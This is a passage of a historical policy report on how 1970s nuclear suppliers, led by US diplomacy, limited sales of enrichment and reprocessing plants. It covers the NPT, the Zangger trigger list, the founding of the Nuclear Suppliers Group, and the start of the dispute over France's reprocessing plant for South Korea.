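# Nuclear supplier states that gave up export sales to limit proliferation in the 1970s

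## What nuclear suppliers sold in the 1970s and why some of it was dangerous

During the 1970s a small group of industrial countries, including the United States, Canada, France, West Germany, Britain and the Soviet Union, exported nuclear reactors and fuel. In a few cases they also sold plants that enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel to recover plutonium. Most of this trade was for generating electricity, but enrichment and reprocessing plants can also produce the explosive material for a nuclear weapon. From the mid-1970s the United States pressed its allies to stop selling such plants to countries without nuclear weapons. Some suppliers promised to make no more such sales, while others kept selling on stricter terms. American pressure led South Korea to back out of buying a French reprocessing plant, but West Germany never cancelled its 1975 agreement with Brazil, the largest of the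 disputed deals.

### From uranium to plutonium

Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238. Only about 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, the form that keeps a chain reaction going in most reactors. Light-water reactors, the most common type, need a higher share of uranium-235, so an enrichment plant raises it first. Present-day fuel for these reactors contains as much as 5 per cent, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear plants. Heavy-water reactors, Canada's speciality, can run on natural uranium without enrichment, but they need heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen.

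Fuel spends about three years in the reactor, according to the *Nuclear Fuel Cycle Overview* from the World Nuclear Association, an industry body. Over that time some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. The spent fuel is mostly uranium, with about one per cent plutonium and some intensely radioactive waste products. Its owner can store it or send it to a reprocessing plant, where remotely operated machines chop it up, acid dissolves it, and chemical treatment separates the plutonium and uranium from the waste. The civil case for reprocessing was that the plutonium could go back into reactors as fuel, saving uranium ore.

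A bomb-maker can get material from either end of the nuclear fuel cycle. An enrichment plant can enrich uranium beyond the low levels used in reactors to the high levels required for weapons, and a reprocessing plant extracts plutonium from spent fuel. Officials came to call both kinds of plant, and the know-how to build them, "sensitive technology."

Castle, Hoiland and colleagues (2012), in *Plutonium Discharge Rates and Spent Nuclear Fuel Inventory Estimates for Nuclear Reactors*, estimated that a typical 1,000-megawatt pressurised light-water reactor discharges 218 kg of plutonium a year. The IAEA's safeguards glossary sets the "significant quantity" of plutonium at 8 kg, roughly the amount with which the agency cannot rule out that a nuclear explosive could be made, allowing for losses in manufacture. One year's spent fuel from such a reactor therefore contains about 27 significant quantities.

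The estimate assumes modern fuel, which yields about twice as much energy per tonne as the fuel of the early plants, but figures from the period are similar. *Nuclear Proliferation and Safeguards*, a 1977 study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), gave about 250 kg of plutonium a year, and 5 to 10 kg as the amount needed for a bomb. The plutonium's quality raised a more serious doubt. Only about half the plutonium in the estimate by Castle and colleagues is plutonium-239, the isotope that weapon designers prefer. According to NPEC, an American non-proliferation research group, the two sides argued throughout the 1970s over whether the mixture from power reactors could make a weapon at all. The IAEA's 8 kg figure applies to this mixture too.

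All this plutonium is of little use to a bomb-maker while it stays inside spent fuel. The IAEA estimates that a state would need one to three months to turn plutonium in irradiated fuel into finished metal parts for a weapon, one to three weeks if it started from separated plutonium compounds, and seven to ten days if it started from plutonium metal. Those estimates assume that every necessary facility already exists and works. A country that has bought only a reactor must first build a reprocessing plant, secretly or openly, which adds to the delay and to the chance of discovery. If it has bought a reprocessing plant too, it may already hold a stock of separated plutonium, legally and under inspection, which its government could later decide to use for weapons.

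Safeguards, meaning the IAEA's accounting and inspection of nuclear material, give weaker protection in that situation. They are meant to detect a diversion early enough for other governments to react, and weeks leave little time for that. Nuclear material is also hard to measure during bulk processing. The GAO, Congress's auditing office, found in 1980 that controls at the US government's own reprocessing plants could not ensure that a diversion would be detected in time, because operators could not accurately account for the material in the spent fuel and in the process and waste streams. The finding did not cover IAEA inspections abroad, but a foreign buyer's plant would have posed the same measurement problem.

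### What the treaty asked of sellers and promised to buyers

The main international rule for this trade was the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in July 1968 and entered into force in 1970. The treaty text, reproduced in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Every other member renounces nuclear explosives and, under Article III, accepts IAEA safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities. Safeguards with this coverage were later called full-scope safeguards.

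Exporters took on a narrower duty under paragraph 2 of Article III, which bars members from providing nuclear material, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing it, to any non-nuclear-weapon state unless the nuclear material concerned is under safeguards. Paragraph 3 adds that safeguards must not hamper economic development or the international exchange of nuclear equipment. Article IV goes further in the buyers' favour, affirming an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and committing all members to the "fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information". A developing country that had signed the treaty could argue with some force that a supplier who refused it a safeguarded reprocessing plant was breaking the bargain.

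The exporters' duty had several gaps:

- It applied to materials and equipment. Designs, training and other know-how fell outside it.
- It ruled out no type of plant. A member could sell enrichment or reprocessing plants to any customer who accepted safeguards on them.
- Buyers outside the treaty could receive safeguarded imports and still run home-built plants without inspection. A 1977 paper in the archive of the FAS, the Federation of American Scientists, gives examples, among them India's reprocessing plant and South Africa's enrichment plant.
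- France, a major exporter, had not signed, and so owed nothing under Article III. It joined only in 1992, the date in doc.surf's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, an online encyclopedia entry.

The drafters also did not define equipment "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear use. Fifteen supplier and would-be supplier states met in Vienna between 1971 and 1974, under the Swiss professor Claude Zangger, to do so. The Zangger Committee's own *History* states that the group wanted common export conditions "on a basis of fair commercial competition", so that no seller could win orders by asking for weaker safeguards than its rivals. The group worked informally and by consensus. Its decisions were not legally binding, and each government applied them through its own export controls.

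The committee agreed on its text in 1972, two years before India's nuclear test made export controls urgent. The IAEA published the text in September 1974 in *Communication Received from Members Regarding the Export of Nuclear Material* (1974). Ten governments, including the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, Canada and West Germany, had written to the agency to say they would follow the rules, but France had not.

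People called the result the trigger list because exporting a listed item triggers safeguards. It covered complete reactors, except very small ones; reactor parts such as pressure vessels and control rods; heavy water and pure graphite above certain quantities; fuel fabrication plants; reprocessing plants; and uranium enrichment equipment. A customer outside the NPT had to promise not to use the resulting material in any nuclear explosive, accept IAEA safeguards, and impose the same conditions if it re-exported the goods. Governments included little detail. For reprocessing, the list covered whole plants but only two specific kinds of equipment, machines for chopping spent fuel and specially shaped tanks for dissolving it. Britain worked to keep the list as short as possible, according to the description of a Foreign Office file in NonPro Archive's *Pages 22-28 from FCO 96991* (2023).

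The list set conditions for selling hardware, but it did not block sales to customers who agreed to them, and it did not cover technical know-how.

### Two shocks, and sellers in need of orders

Two events within a year changed what suppliers wanted from this trade, in opposite ways. The first was the oil crisis. After the Middle East war of October 1973, the price of oil quadrupled, and governments that depended on imported oil turned to nuclear power. *Atoms for Brazil, dangers for all*, a critical account of the Brazilian deal by the journalist Norman Gall (1976), reports that West Germany planned some 40 power stations, which would raise the nuclear share of its electricity from 7 per cent in 1974 to 45 per cent in 1985. Countries also needed exports to pay for more expensive oil, and a reactor was a very large export. Gall quotes Senator Abraham Ribicoff on "a desperate need to sell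 and a desperate need to buy".

US firms won 85 per cent of nuclear export orders through 1972 but 42 per cent in the following three years, according to GAO's *Overview of Nuclear Export Policies of Major Foreign Supplier Nations* (1977). France and West Germany had become the leading foreign sellers of light-water reactors. The United States had helped create some of this competition, since Siemens, the senior partner in the West German reactor builder Kraftwerk Union, had developed its design under licence from the American firm Westinghouse.

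Washington then damaged its reputation as a fuel supplier. In July 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission, which enriched uranium for most of the non-communist world's reactors, stopped signing new contracts because orders had exceeded the capacity of its three plants. It also downgraded existing contracts for 45 foreign reactors, ten of them West German, to "conditional". The stoppage cannot explain the whole fall in the American share, since the GAO's three-year period began well before it, but it gave customers a practical reason to want their own enrichment plants, whether or not they wanted weapons.

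French and West German firms could meet that wish. Gall describes both as still marginal in the world industry, while inflation, delays and public opposition were holding back construction at home. To win reactor orders, they offered enrichment and reprocessing technology as what he calls "sweeteners", which American law did not allow US firms to match. US firms were under growing pressure too, as utilities ordered only 7 nuclear plants in the United States in 1975, against 18 abroad. If Gall is right, an enrichment or reprocessing plant was commercially valuable largely because of the reactor contracts that came with it, so a supplier that gave up selling the plant also risked losing those contracts.

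The face value of a lost nuclear contract overstates what the selling country lost, because many sales were subsidized. Gall cites a study for the Atomic Energy Commission by the consultants Richard J. Barber Associates, which found that vendors had sold many early plants below cost and that governments hid much of the subsidy. West Germany gave Argentina a five-year interest-free loan to secure a Siemens sale, and France lent Spain 90 per cent of the cost of a reactor. The United States had given India a $74 million aid loan at 0.75 per cent interest for its first nuclear power plant. The consultants also thought forecasts of demand in developing countries were too optimistic, and reactor orders did collapse later in the decade.

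The second shock came in May 1974, when India exploded a nuclear device that it described as peaceful. The plutonium came from Cirus, a research reactor at Trombay, near Bombay. Canada had donated the reactor in 1956, and the US Atomic Energy Commission had supplied heavy water for it. Not everyone accepted at first that the heavy water was American. *Foreign nuclear sales continue*, a 1976 trade article, says it "most probably" was.

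Small reactors like Cirus yield enough plutonium for one or a few weapons a year, while a large power reactor yields enough for dozens, according to *Findings on Plutonium* by the Canadian campaign group CCNR. India could use the plutonium from Cirus because it had also built a plant to separate it, and neither the reactor nor the plant was under IAEA safeguards. The separation plant was Indian, but while building it, senior Indian scientists repeatedly visited the American reprocessing plant in Idaho and questioned the staff about technical problems. India's test was strong evidence that the ability to separate plutonium mattered more than the size of the reactor, and that know-how could spread without the sale of a plant.

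India broke no NPT obligation, since it had never joined the treaty, but the case exposed a gap in the rules. Canada, which had supplied India, ended its nuclear cooperation with the country. The United States, another supplier, had to change its policy more, because President Nixon had come to office sceptical of the NPT. *Eight Lost Years?*, a study of policy under Nixon and Ford, traces this history in detail. By 1975 the United States had brought the main exporters, including France, into talks in London on common guidelines. It was asking French and West German firms to give up their best selling point when they most needed orders.

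### Four ways to give up a sale

A sale can end, shrink or never happen for different reasons, and the seller does not always choose the loss. This report uses four terms to distinguish these cases.

- Cancellation: the supplier ends a contract that it has already signed. It loses known revenue and may owe compensation, and other customers may come to doubt its word.
- Renunciation: the supplier promises to make no further sales of a certain kind but leaves signed contracts in force. The cost depends on orders that might have come, so it is hard to measure and may be close to nothing.
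- Conditioning: the supplier goes on selling, but on stricter terms. It loses only those customers who refuse the terms or find a more lenient seller. The trigger list was conditioning of this kind.
- Buyer withdrawal: the customer gives up the purchase, usually under pressure from a third country. The supplier loses the business without having chosen to, and may even collect compensation.

One deal can pass through several of these stages. For example, a supplier may first add conditions and cancel only after the buyer refuses them. A sale lost for lack of capacity, money or demand is not restraint, even when it keeps the same equipment from the same buyers. In July 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission turned away a great deal of foreign enrichment business, more visibly than any European supplier gave up trade that year, but it did so because its plants were full.

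## The founding of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, 1974–1978

American officials were already planning talks among nuclear suppliers when India tested a nuclear device in May 1974. In March, a National Security Council committee had proposed asking other exporters to accept limits on enrichment and reprocessing sales, according to the National Security Archive's document collection *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014). The Zangger Committee's trigger list did not cover technology, and France, which took no part in that committee, might sell listed items without safeguards.

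After the test, the proposal became policy. On 3 June Henry Kissinger, Secretary of State and President Nixon's national security adviser, passed on the President's approval. *National Security Decision Memorandum 255* (NSDM 255; Kissinger 1974) set four main subjects for the talks: the physical security of weapons-usable material; common principles for selling enrichment technology; stricter terms, or no sale, where there were special hazards; and multinational plants for enrichment, fuel fabrication and reprocessing.

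### The choice of a small, quiet conference

At a staff meeting on 12 July, Kissinger was willing to assume that the spread of nuclear weapons was probably inevitable, but he wanted to slow it down. Fred Iklé, director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought the aim should be to delay it by ten to fifteen years. According to the State Department's *Minutes of Secretary of State Kissinger's Analytical Staff Meeting*, Kissinger said suppliers had to agree not to compete over "who offers the least intrusive safeguards" and not to take over a customer that another supplier had cut off for breaking the rules. One official warned him that the Zangger Committee's record gave no cause for optimism, because every member was watching its competitive position.

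On 2 August Kissinger decided to go ahead, beginning with approaches to Moscow and Paris. He told his staff that he did not want the United States "charging around the world, like Don Quixote". A suppliers' group fitted his argument that any new nuclear power would threaten fifty other countries before it threatened America, and that those countries should therefore share the work.

Later that month, in *U.S. Policy on Nuclear Proliferation*, Iklé and Winston Lord, the head of the State Department's policy planning staff, offered him a choice of two conferences. The first would bring together the seven main suppliers: the United States, France, the Soviet Union, Japan, West Germany, Britain and Canada. The second would add countries such as the Netherlands, Sweden, South Africa, Australia and India, and would attract much more publicity.

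Most of the department's bureaus preferred the small conference. Seven governments could agree more easily than sixteen or twenty, and France was more likely to attend. Officials also expected India to play a "spoiling role" at a large conference, posing as the defender of countries without nuclear industries. The memorandum acknowledged that a small meeting would look "cartel-like", which might put off Japan, and suggested that the seven describe themselves as a nucleus that could grow. Kissinger chose the small conference on 7 September.

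### The fear of being undercut

Competition over safeguards is a collective action problem: every supplier might be better off if all held back, yet each has a reason not to. In an example with invented numbers, two suppliers bid for a reactor contract worth 10 to the winner. Each can offer the reactor alone or add a reprocessing plant to please the buyer. If both make the same offer, each has an even chance of winning, worth 5 on average. If only one adds the plant, that supplier wins. If the buyer gets a plant, each supplier loses 3 in security, whichever of them sold it.

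| | B offers the reactor alone | B adds the plant |
|---|---|---|
| A offers the reactor alone | A 5, B 5 | A −3, B 7 |
| A adds the plant | A 7, B −3 | A 2, B 2 |

A gains by adding the plant whatever B does. It gets 7 instead of 5 if B holds back, and 2 instead of −3 if B adds the plant too. B faces the same choice, so both add the plant and get 2 each, when they could have had 5 each by holding back.

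The outcome changes if suppliers expect more harm. With a harm of 6, a supplier that adds the plant while its rival holds back gets only 4, which is worse than the 5 it would get by also holding back. It would then add the plant only if it expected its rival to do so. Suppliers in this position will hold back without the threat of penalties if each is confident that the other will too.

In 1974 France was the rival that other suppliers worried about. It had not signed the NPT, it judged nuclear exports case by case, and in October American intelligence reported that it was signing new contracts. West Germany told Washington that it would attend a conference if all the key suppliers did, which in practice meant France. Japan had not replied by December. American officials thought neither country was likely to join without France. A group without these three would have consisted of the United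 States, Britain, Canada and the Soviet Union, which already favoured strict controls. France and West Germany, the leading foreign competitors in light-water reactors, would have remained free to offer easier terms.

### What France asked for

France had its own reasons to limit proliferation. Kissinger's advisers thought France would not want new nuclear powers to erode its status, or new enrichment plants to compete with the ones it was investing in. It also depended on the United States for highly enriched uranium. President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, who took office in May 1974, was more worried about proliferation than the Americans realised.

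French officials were mainly concerned about how the group would look. They told the Americans that they feared joining a "cartel" of nuclear haves, being "isolated" at a conference and being pressed to adopt policies they could not accept. If they refused, others might treat France as a "renegade". *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025), a history of the group based largely on British archives, reports that they also would not agree to any permanent institution.

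President Ford, who had succeeded Nixon in August, asked Giscard in December 1974 to let France take part. Months of talks followed, and the news that West Germany was negotiating a loosely safeguarded sale to Brazil made them more urgent. In April 1975 the French foreign minister, Jean Sauvagnargues, asked for assurances that decisions would be made by consensus, that they would not apply to contracts already signed, and that meetings would be confidential. Kissinger gave these assurances to the French ambassador on 18 April and confirmed them in a letter.

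The seven governments met in London on 23 April. *Follow-on Nuclear Suppliers Conference*, a report to Kissinger by the National Security Council aides Elliott and Lodal, reported general agreement on four conditions for nuclear exports: no use in explosives, IAEA safeguards on the exported items, physical security, and the same terms for any resale. The main dispute was over sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants. France would not make these sales depend on full-scope safeguards, West Germany generally supported France, and the others would not accept stricter conditions than France did.

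### What the promise of consensus cost

The group decided by consensus, so any member could veto a proposal. The main proposal to fail for this reason was full-scope safeguards, which would have made inspection of all the buyer's nuclear plants a condition of any sale. The alternative, "project safeguards", covered only the imported items and what they produced. Canada, whose reactor had supplied India's plutonium, pressed for the full-scope rule. French diplomats called it "tantamount to imposing NPT obligations", and they refused to impose those while France stayed outside the treaty.

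Stewart reports that in the summer of 1975 Britain counted four of the seven suppliers in favour of full-scope safeguards and thought two more would follow if France agreed. British officials explored a substitute called contamination, under which any plant that handled safeguarded material would come under safeguards. The French suggested that a traditional version of the principle, which applied safeguards to material produced in exported plants, could be "the practical equivalent" of Canada's proposal. It would not have been equivalent for a country that ran its own reactor and reprocessing plant on its own uranium, because those plants might never have handled safeguarded material.

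The first American paper had included the substance of full-scope safeguards, but Kissinger would not side with Canada against France. Canada gave way, and France agreed only to consider the question again later.

The group did not ban sensitive exports. The United States had proposed requiring that any enrichment or reprocessing plant be multinationally owned, with the supplier taking part in its management. Other governments strongly opposed this, and the group made it a recommendation instead.

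Disputed sales that suppliers had already arranged, such as the French plant for Pakistan, remained a matter for bilateral talks. Shortly before the London meeting, Sonnenfeldt, Lodal and Elliott (1975) told Kissinger in *Verification Panel Meeting on Non-Proliferation* that the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and parts of the State Department wanted to stop the French and West German reprocessing sales then close to agreement. The three advised against trying, because neither government was likely to reverse itself and the attempt could endanger a common understanding on future sales.

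Kissinger might have obtained more if he had known how worried Giscard was. But a harder line on full-scope safeguards would probably have failed, since France kept refusing them throughout the Carter administration's 1977 campaign.

### From a secret understanding to a published text

The seven suppliers completed their guidelines in November 1975 and kept them secret. They regarded the guidelines as "common policies" that each government would apply through its own export controls. The guidelines were not an international agreement. Belgium, Italy, the Netherlands, Sweden, East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia joined in 1976, and Switzerland waited to join until it had ratified the NPT.

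In September 1977 the fifteen members agreed on a revised text and decided to make it public. Each sent a copy to the IAEA in January 1978, and the agency published it the next month as information circular INFCIRC/254. The IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines* (1978) reproduces the governments' letters, the sixteen paragraphs of the guidelines and the trigger list.

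Stewart finds that the published version kept the main provisions of the 1975 one. The State Department's *Nuclear Suppliers Meeting* (1977), a telegram assessing the September meeting, describes three changes. Paragraph 5 now anticipated a joint review of safeguards requirements, paragraph 12 increased support for IAEA safeguards, and paragraph 14 strengthened the response to violations.

The published guidelines apply to exports to non-nuclear-weapon states. Before a supplier delivers anything on the trigger list, the buyer's government must formally rule out any use that would result in a nuclear explosive device. That wording covers so-called peaceful explosions such as India's.

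The trigger list follows the Zangger Committee's, with heavy-water production plants added. Suppliers may export listed items only under IAEA safeguards, and they must consult one another before making an exception. Buyers must protect nuclear material against theft and sabotage. The strictest rules apply to 2 kg or more of plutonium that is not in irradiated fuel, and to 5 kg or more of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to at least 20 per cent. Only people the authorities have found trustworthy may enter the places where these materials are kept, and guards must be in close contact with armed or other response forces.

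Paragraph 7 of the guidelines states that suppliers "should exercise restraint" in transferring enrichment and reprocessing plants, the associated technology and weapons-usable material. It does not define restraint or identify any sale that would be unacceptable. A supplier that sells such a plant should encourage the buyer to accept supplier involvement or multinational participation. The next paragraph is firmer, requiring the buyer of an enrichment plant to agree not to produce uranium enriched above 20 per cent without the supplier's consent. Suppliers should also try, "whenever appropriate and practicable", to secure a say in how the buyer reprocesses, stores and uses weapons-usable material.

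The rules on copied plants went well beyond the Zangger list. A country that bought an enrichment, reprocessing or heavy-water plant, or the technology for one, had to accept safeguards on any plant of the same type that it later built and started up within an agreed period of at least 20 years. During that period suppliers presumed that any plant using the same process was a copy, so nobody had to prove where the design came from. For example, a country that bought a reprocessing plant using solvent extraction, the usual chemical method, could not exempt a second one from inspection by calling it a purely national design.

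However, the definition of technology covered only "technical data in physical form" that the supplying country had designated as important. It left out the skills that foreign engineers acquired through training, although the experience of India's scientists in Idaho had already shown that such knowledge was valuable.

A buyer that wants to pass on listed items must obtain the same assurances from the new recipient. For sensitive plants and technology, heavy water and weapons-usable material, it also needs the original supplier's consent.

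Finally, suppliers agreed to consult on sensitive cases when they thought it appropriate, and to do so promptly if a buyer exploded a nuclear device or broke its safeguards commitments. While they consult, no supplier should undermine measures that another may take against the buyer. This partly answered Kissinger's worry about one supplier replacing another. The group may then agree to stop nuclear exports to that buyer. The guidelines provide no penalty for a supplier that ignores them, and amending them requires unanimous consent.

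### How far the guidelines changed the incentives

In the example of the two suppliers, suppose that a supplier that breaks a common guideline loses 3 in goodwill among its allies, and that the harm from a plant is again 3. If its rival holds back, a supplier now gets 4 by adding the plant and 5 by holding back too. But a supplier that expects its rival to add the plant will still add it as well, because doing so gives −1 and holding back gives −3. A political penalty of this size can therefore keep both from adding the plant only while each trusts the other to hold back. Regular consultation can help build that trust, even without legal force.

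This mechanism works only if suppliers can tell when someone breaks the rule. The guidelines set such a rule for safeguards. A member that sold a reactor without safeguards would have violated a clear common condition, giving its competitors good reason to complain. In their letters to the IAEA, all fifteen governments wrote that sellers should no longer compete over safeguards and pledges of peaceful use. The guidelines did much to end that competition in ordinary reactor sales.

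The guidelines changed much less for sensitive plants. A supplier could sell a safeguarded reprocessing plant and still claim to have exercised restraint, perhaps by refusing other customers or insisting on tougher terms. Any penalty would have to come from American diplomacy, which Washington could have used without the guidelines. Apart from the undefined call for restraint, the guidelines almost entirely set conditions on sales and did not end any kind of sale.

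George Vest, the State Department official who led the American effort, told Kissinger that the text closed "many of the loopholes" in earlier supply agreements and put France and West Germany on record in favour of restricting sensitive technology. He acknowledged that it could not stop countries from developing nuclear capabilities on their own. In 1976 the United States asked members for a "long term and stable regime of restraint", in effect a moratorium on sensitive exports. The French were supportive, but the West Germans were uneasy. The Americans would have had little reason to ask if they had believed that the 1975 text already prevented such sales.

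There is little evidence that the talks changed contracts. In July 1975, before the guidelines existed, French officials told their partners that they had considerably tightened the safeguards on the reprocessing plant for Pakistan. This is better evidence for the effect of the talks than for that of the guidelines, but Giscard's own concern may explain the change just as well.

Members also differed in what they could or would enforce. Belgium, Japan and Switzerland told the IAEA in 1978 that they did not yet have the laws to apply the technology rules in full. Poland and Czechoslovakia went beyond the guidelines by promising to supply only countries with full-scope safeguards, and the Soviet Union urged everyone to adopt that rule. The Soviet bloc probably lost few sales, since the Soviet Union had not been a major nuclear exporter when the talks began.

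### The cartel objection

Many developing countries saw the group as a cartel of sellers meeting in secret to decide what others could buy, as France had feared they would. Countries that had joined the NPT had particular reason to complain because the guidelines called for restraint towards them too, despite the promise in Article IV. France had insisted that the rules apply equally to members and non-members of the treaty because it considered any distinction discriminatory.

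The lack of a full-scope rule put NPT members at a disadvantage. They had to open all their nuclear activities to inspection, while a country outside the treaty could buy the same reactor and accept safeguards on that reactor alone. Sonnenfeldt and his colleagues expected complaints about this at the treaty's review conference in May 1975. They recognised that suppliers could make the obligations equal only by requiring full-scope safeguards from non-members, which France would not accept.

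The guidelines also distinguished between states with and without nuclear weapons, covering only exports to those without them. In 1977 West Germany, with some support from Japan and Canada, tried unsuccessfully to change the paragraph that set this limit. It argued that many of the provisions, such as those on physical security, should apply to all states. Britain's aims for the talks had included protecting its own status as a nuclear-weapon state.

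In their letters to the IAEA, most of the suppliers replied that they recognised the need for nuclear power and wanted only to avoid contributing to the spread of weapons. The State Department would have preferred not to publish the rules until the group had adopted full-scope safeguards, but it saw some merit in using publication to counter the charge of a "secret cartel". It suspected that outsiders thought the rules were stricter than they were.

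The reply was largely convincing for reactors and fuel. The guidelines did not fix prices, divide markets or deny a reactor to any customer willing to accept the conditions. They did restrict suppliers from competing by offering looser conditions, but such competition would have made diversion easier. The objection was stronger for enrichment and reprocessing, because the suppliers had agreed, however vaguely, to withhold goods that the NPT allowed its members to buy under safeguards, and the customers had no say. In November 1975 the group discussed bringing in customer countries but made no decision.

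### Lapse, revival and the exception for India

The Carter administration, which took office in January 1977, reversed Kissinger's approach and pressed the group to require full-scope safeguards, a condition that Congress wrote into American law in 1978. France and West Germany still refused. By September 1977, the French were threatening to stop taking an active part in meetings, and the Soviets were threatening to leave because they saw no hope of progress. American diplomats concentrated on keeping the group together. They obtained a promise to meet again in 1978 "as necessary", but only a working group met that year.

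Stewart attributes the lapse mainly to French resistance and to Carter's decision to concentrate on reprocessing. The United States had launched the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation, a study of ways to reduce proliferation risks from civil nuclear power, and the dispute over full-scope safeguards could wait until the study ended. Joseph Nye, the senior official responsible for the policy, told Stewart that this had kicked the issue "into the long grass". West Germany, Britain and the Soviet Union had wanted more meetings.

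The group stopped meeting before it had dealt with dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. As early as 1976 Britain knew that Pakistan might be trying to buy inverters, electrical devices that can power enrichment centrifuges but were not on the trigger list. In 1978 British officials decided to control inverter exports and planned to approach eleven other countries that made inverters or might be able to. A Department of Trade official reluctantly accepted the decision but thought it essential to persuade other possible suppliers to follow, since a British refusal would achieve little if Pakistan could buy the same equipment elsewhere.

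Stewart argues that the group would probably have coordinated such controls if it had kept meeting, but his own evidence gives some reason to doubt this. Britain was wary of involving the Soviet Union in a matter concerning Pakistan, and France preferred informal approaches, so the two governments might have bypassed the group even if it had still been meeting.

The discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme prompted the suppliers to meet again in The Hague in March 1991. France had by then signalled that it would accept full-scope safeguards, and it joined the NPT in August 1992. In Warsaw in the spring of 1992, the group made full-scope safeguards a condition of all significant new nuclear exports to non-nuclear-weapon states, with exceptions for safety and existing contracts. It also adopted controls on dual-use goods. Members still could not agree to go beyond "restraint" on enrichment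 and reprocessing, and the issue stayed on their agenda for much of the next two decades.

In 2008 the group exempted India from the full-scope rule, allowing members to sell it reactors and fuel even though India had never joined the NPT and kept its weapons programme outside safeguards. In the National Security Archive's account, the exception "haunts the nonproliferation regime" because the country whose test had prompted the suppliers to organise no longer had to meet their main condition. In 2025 Stewart still called the group the main way nuclear exporters coordinate their policies. Its guidelines remain voluntary, and it still works by consensus, as Kissinger promised the French in 1975.

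## The French reprocessing plant for South Korea, 1975–1976

When the main nuclear suppliers first met in London in April 1975, a French company had just signed a contract to supply South Korea with a small reprocessing plant. The suppliers' rules would not cover existing contracts, so the United States dealt with this sale separately and put nearly all the pressure on South Korea. South Korea refused for several months, then gave up the plant in January 1976.

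### The plant and President Park's weapons programme

South Korea first sought reprocessing technology from American and Japanese companies in January 1972. Washington objected, and in May Seoul approached France. France's atomic energy commission, the CEA, exchanged a non-binding memorandum with Seoul in October 1974. On 12 April 1975 the firm Saint-Gobain Techniques Nouvelles signed a contract with the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute, and in September the IAEA approved a safeguards agreement. Choi and Lee (2024) trace the deal through Korean archives in *The Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers*.

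American officials calculated that the pilot plant could separate 20 kg of plutonium in a year of uninterrupted operation, according to Burr's (2017) guide to the declassified American documents, *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I*. That is less than a tenth of what a large power reactor discharges in a year, but two and a half times the IAEA's significant quantity. The plant's full price is unclear, but Saint-Gobain had spent $4 million by July 1975. By comparison, the American credits planned for a single Korean reactor came to $249 million.

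The American embassy had been suspicious since July 1974, when the ambassador, Philip Habib, reported a "visceral feeling" that most senior Korean defence planners wanted to be able to make nuclear weapons eventually. In November Kissinger's advisers told him that President Park Chung-hee had talked to Korean journalists about ordering scientists to build atomic bombs by 1977. The advisers thought South Korea could have a weapon by 1980 if it violated its safeguards. A less alarming interagency study in January 1975 estimated that the country could have nuclear weapons and missiles to carry them within ten years.

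President Park Chung Hee doubted that the United States would go on defending South Korea. The Nixon administration had decided in 1970 to withdraw 20,000 of its 63,000 troops from the country, and South Vietnam collapsed in April 1975. In June he told the *Washington Post* that South Korea would have to develop its own nuclear capability if it lost American nuclear protection.

The CIA later saw the programme as more modest. *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb* (Hayes and Moon, 2011) describes an agency report of June 1978, which found that Park had authorised weapons design in December 1974 to acquire the capacity to build bombs, but had not decided to build any. The secret programme, Project 890, had about fifty people working on warheads and five times as many on missiles. The warhead team quarrelled, lacked technical competence and apparently made little progress.

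### Why Kissinger did not rely on safeguards

In July 1975 Kissinger had to decide whether to press South Korea, an ally, over the plant. South Korea had just ratified the NPT, the plant would be under safeguards, and Seoul had accepted that it needed American consent to reprocess fuel from American-supplied reactors. In *Approach to South Korea on Reprocessing*, Lodal and Elliott gave Kissinger two options. He could keep trying to stop the purchase, or he could rely on the treaty, IAEA inspection and the suppliers' forthcoming rules.

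They saw difficulties both in pressing South Korea to give up the plant and in relying on its undertakings. Pressure might antagonise the Koreans and would not remove Park's reasons for wanting a weapon. He could approach another seller, such as West Germany, or eventually build a plant himself. It would also be awkward to negotiate common export rules in London while treating them as inadequate for Korea. But some members of Congress regarded Korea's undertakings as "paper assurances", and if the plant went ahead, its neighbours would assume that it was working on a bomb whatever it had signed. North Korea would ask its allies for a similar plant, and a South Korean weapon might persuade Japan to build one.

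Kissinger chose to continue. Burr notes that the decision was easier because France and Canada accepted the American aim and Congress was already treating cancellation as a condition for reactor loans.

Even inspections that would detect any diversion could not stop a future South Korean government from renouncing its commitments and keeping the plant. When a Korean official offered to open the plant to American inspectors, Myron Kratzer, the acting head of the State Department's science bureau, replied that the basic concern was a plutonium facility "physically present" in South Korea.

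In November, Habib and Lord (1975) gave Kissinger further reasons to reject the offer of American inspection in *Korean Reprocessing*. Habib was by then the assistant secretary of state for East Asia. They argued that the United States would have to vouch for a programme it distrusted, as it had with Israel's Dimona reactor, where Israeli restrictions had weakened American inspections until Washington abandoned them. The threat of losing American troops might deter Seoul from expelling the inspectors, but then the troops would have to stay indefinitely to keep the plant peaceful.

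Kratzer's bureau disagreed with part of this. It supported another appeal to Seoul, but if that failed, it would have accepted the plant under special controls, including close American involvement. It thought Park might want only the option of building a weapon, and it questioned how far the United States could legitimately press an NPT member to give up a small plant with a plausible civil purpose. The CIA's later findings support the bureau's reading of Park's intentions but do not settle the policy dispute, because the other officials argued that South Korea needed the plant whether it wanted a finished bomb or only the ability to make one quickly.

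### The pressure on Seoul

Richard Sneider, who had replaced Habib as ambassador, advised Washington early in 1975 to avoid "pussy-footing". In August he asked the Korean science minister, and then the acting foreign minister, Lho Shin-yong, to cancel the contract. Lho refused on 8 September, saying that the plant was for study and research, that Japan was doing the same without having ratified the NPT, and that cancelling would damage Korea's credibility with France. Sneider replied that Seoul was endangering an American loan for its second power reactor, Kori-2.

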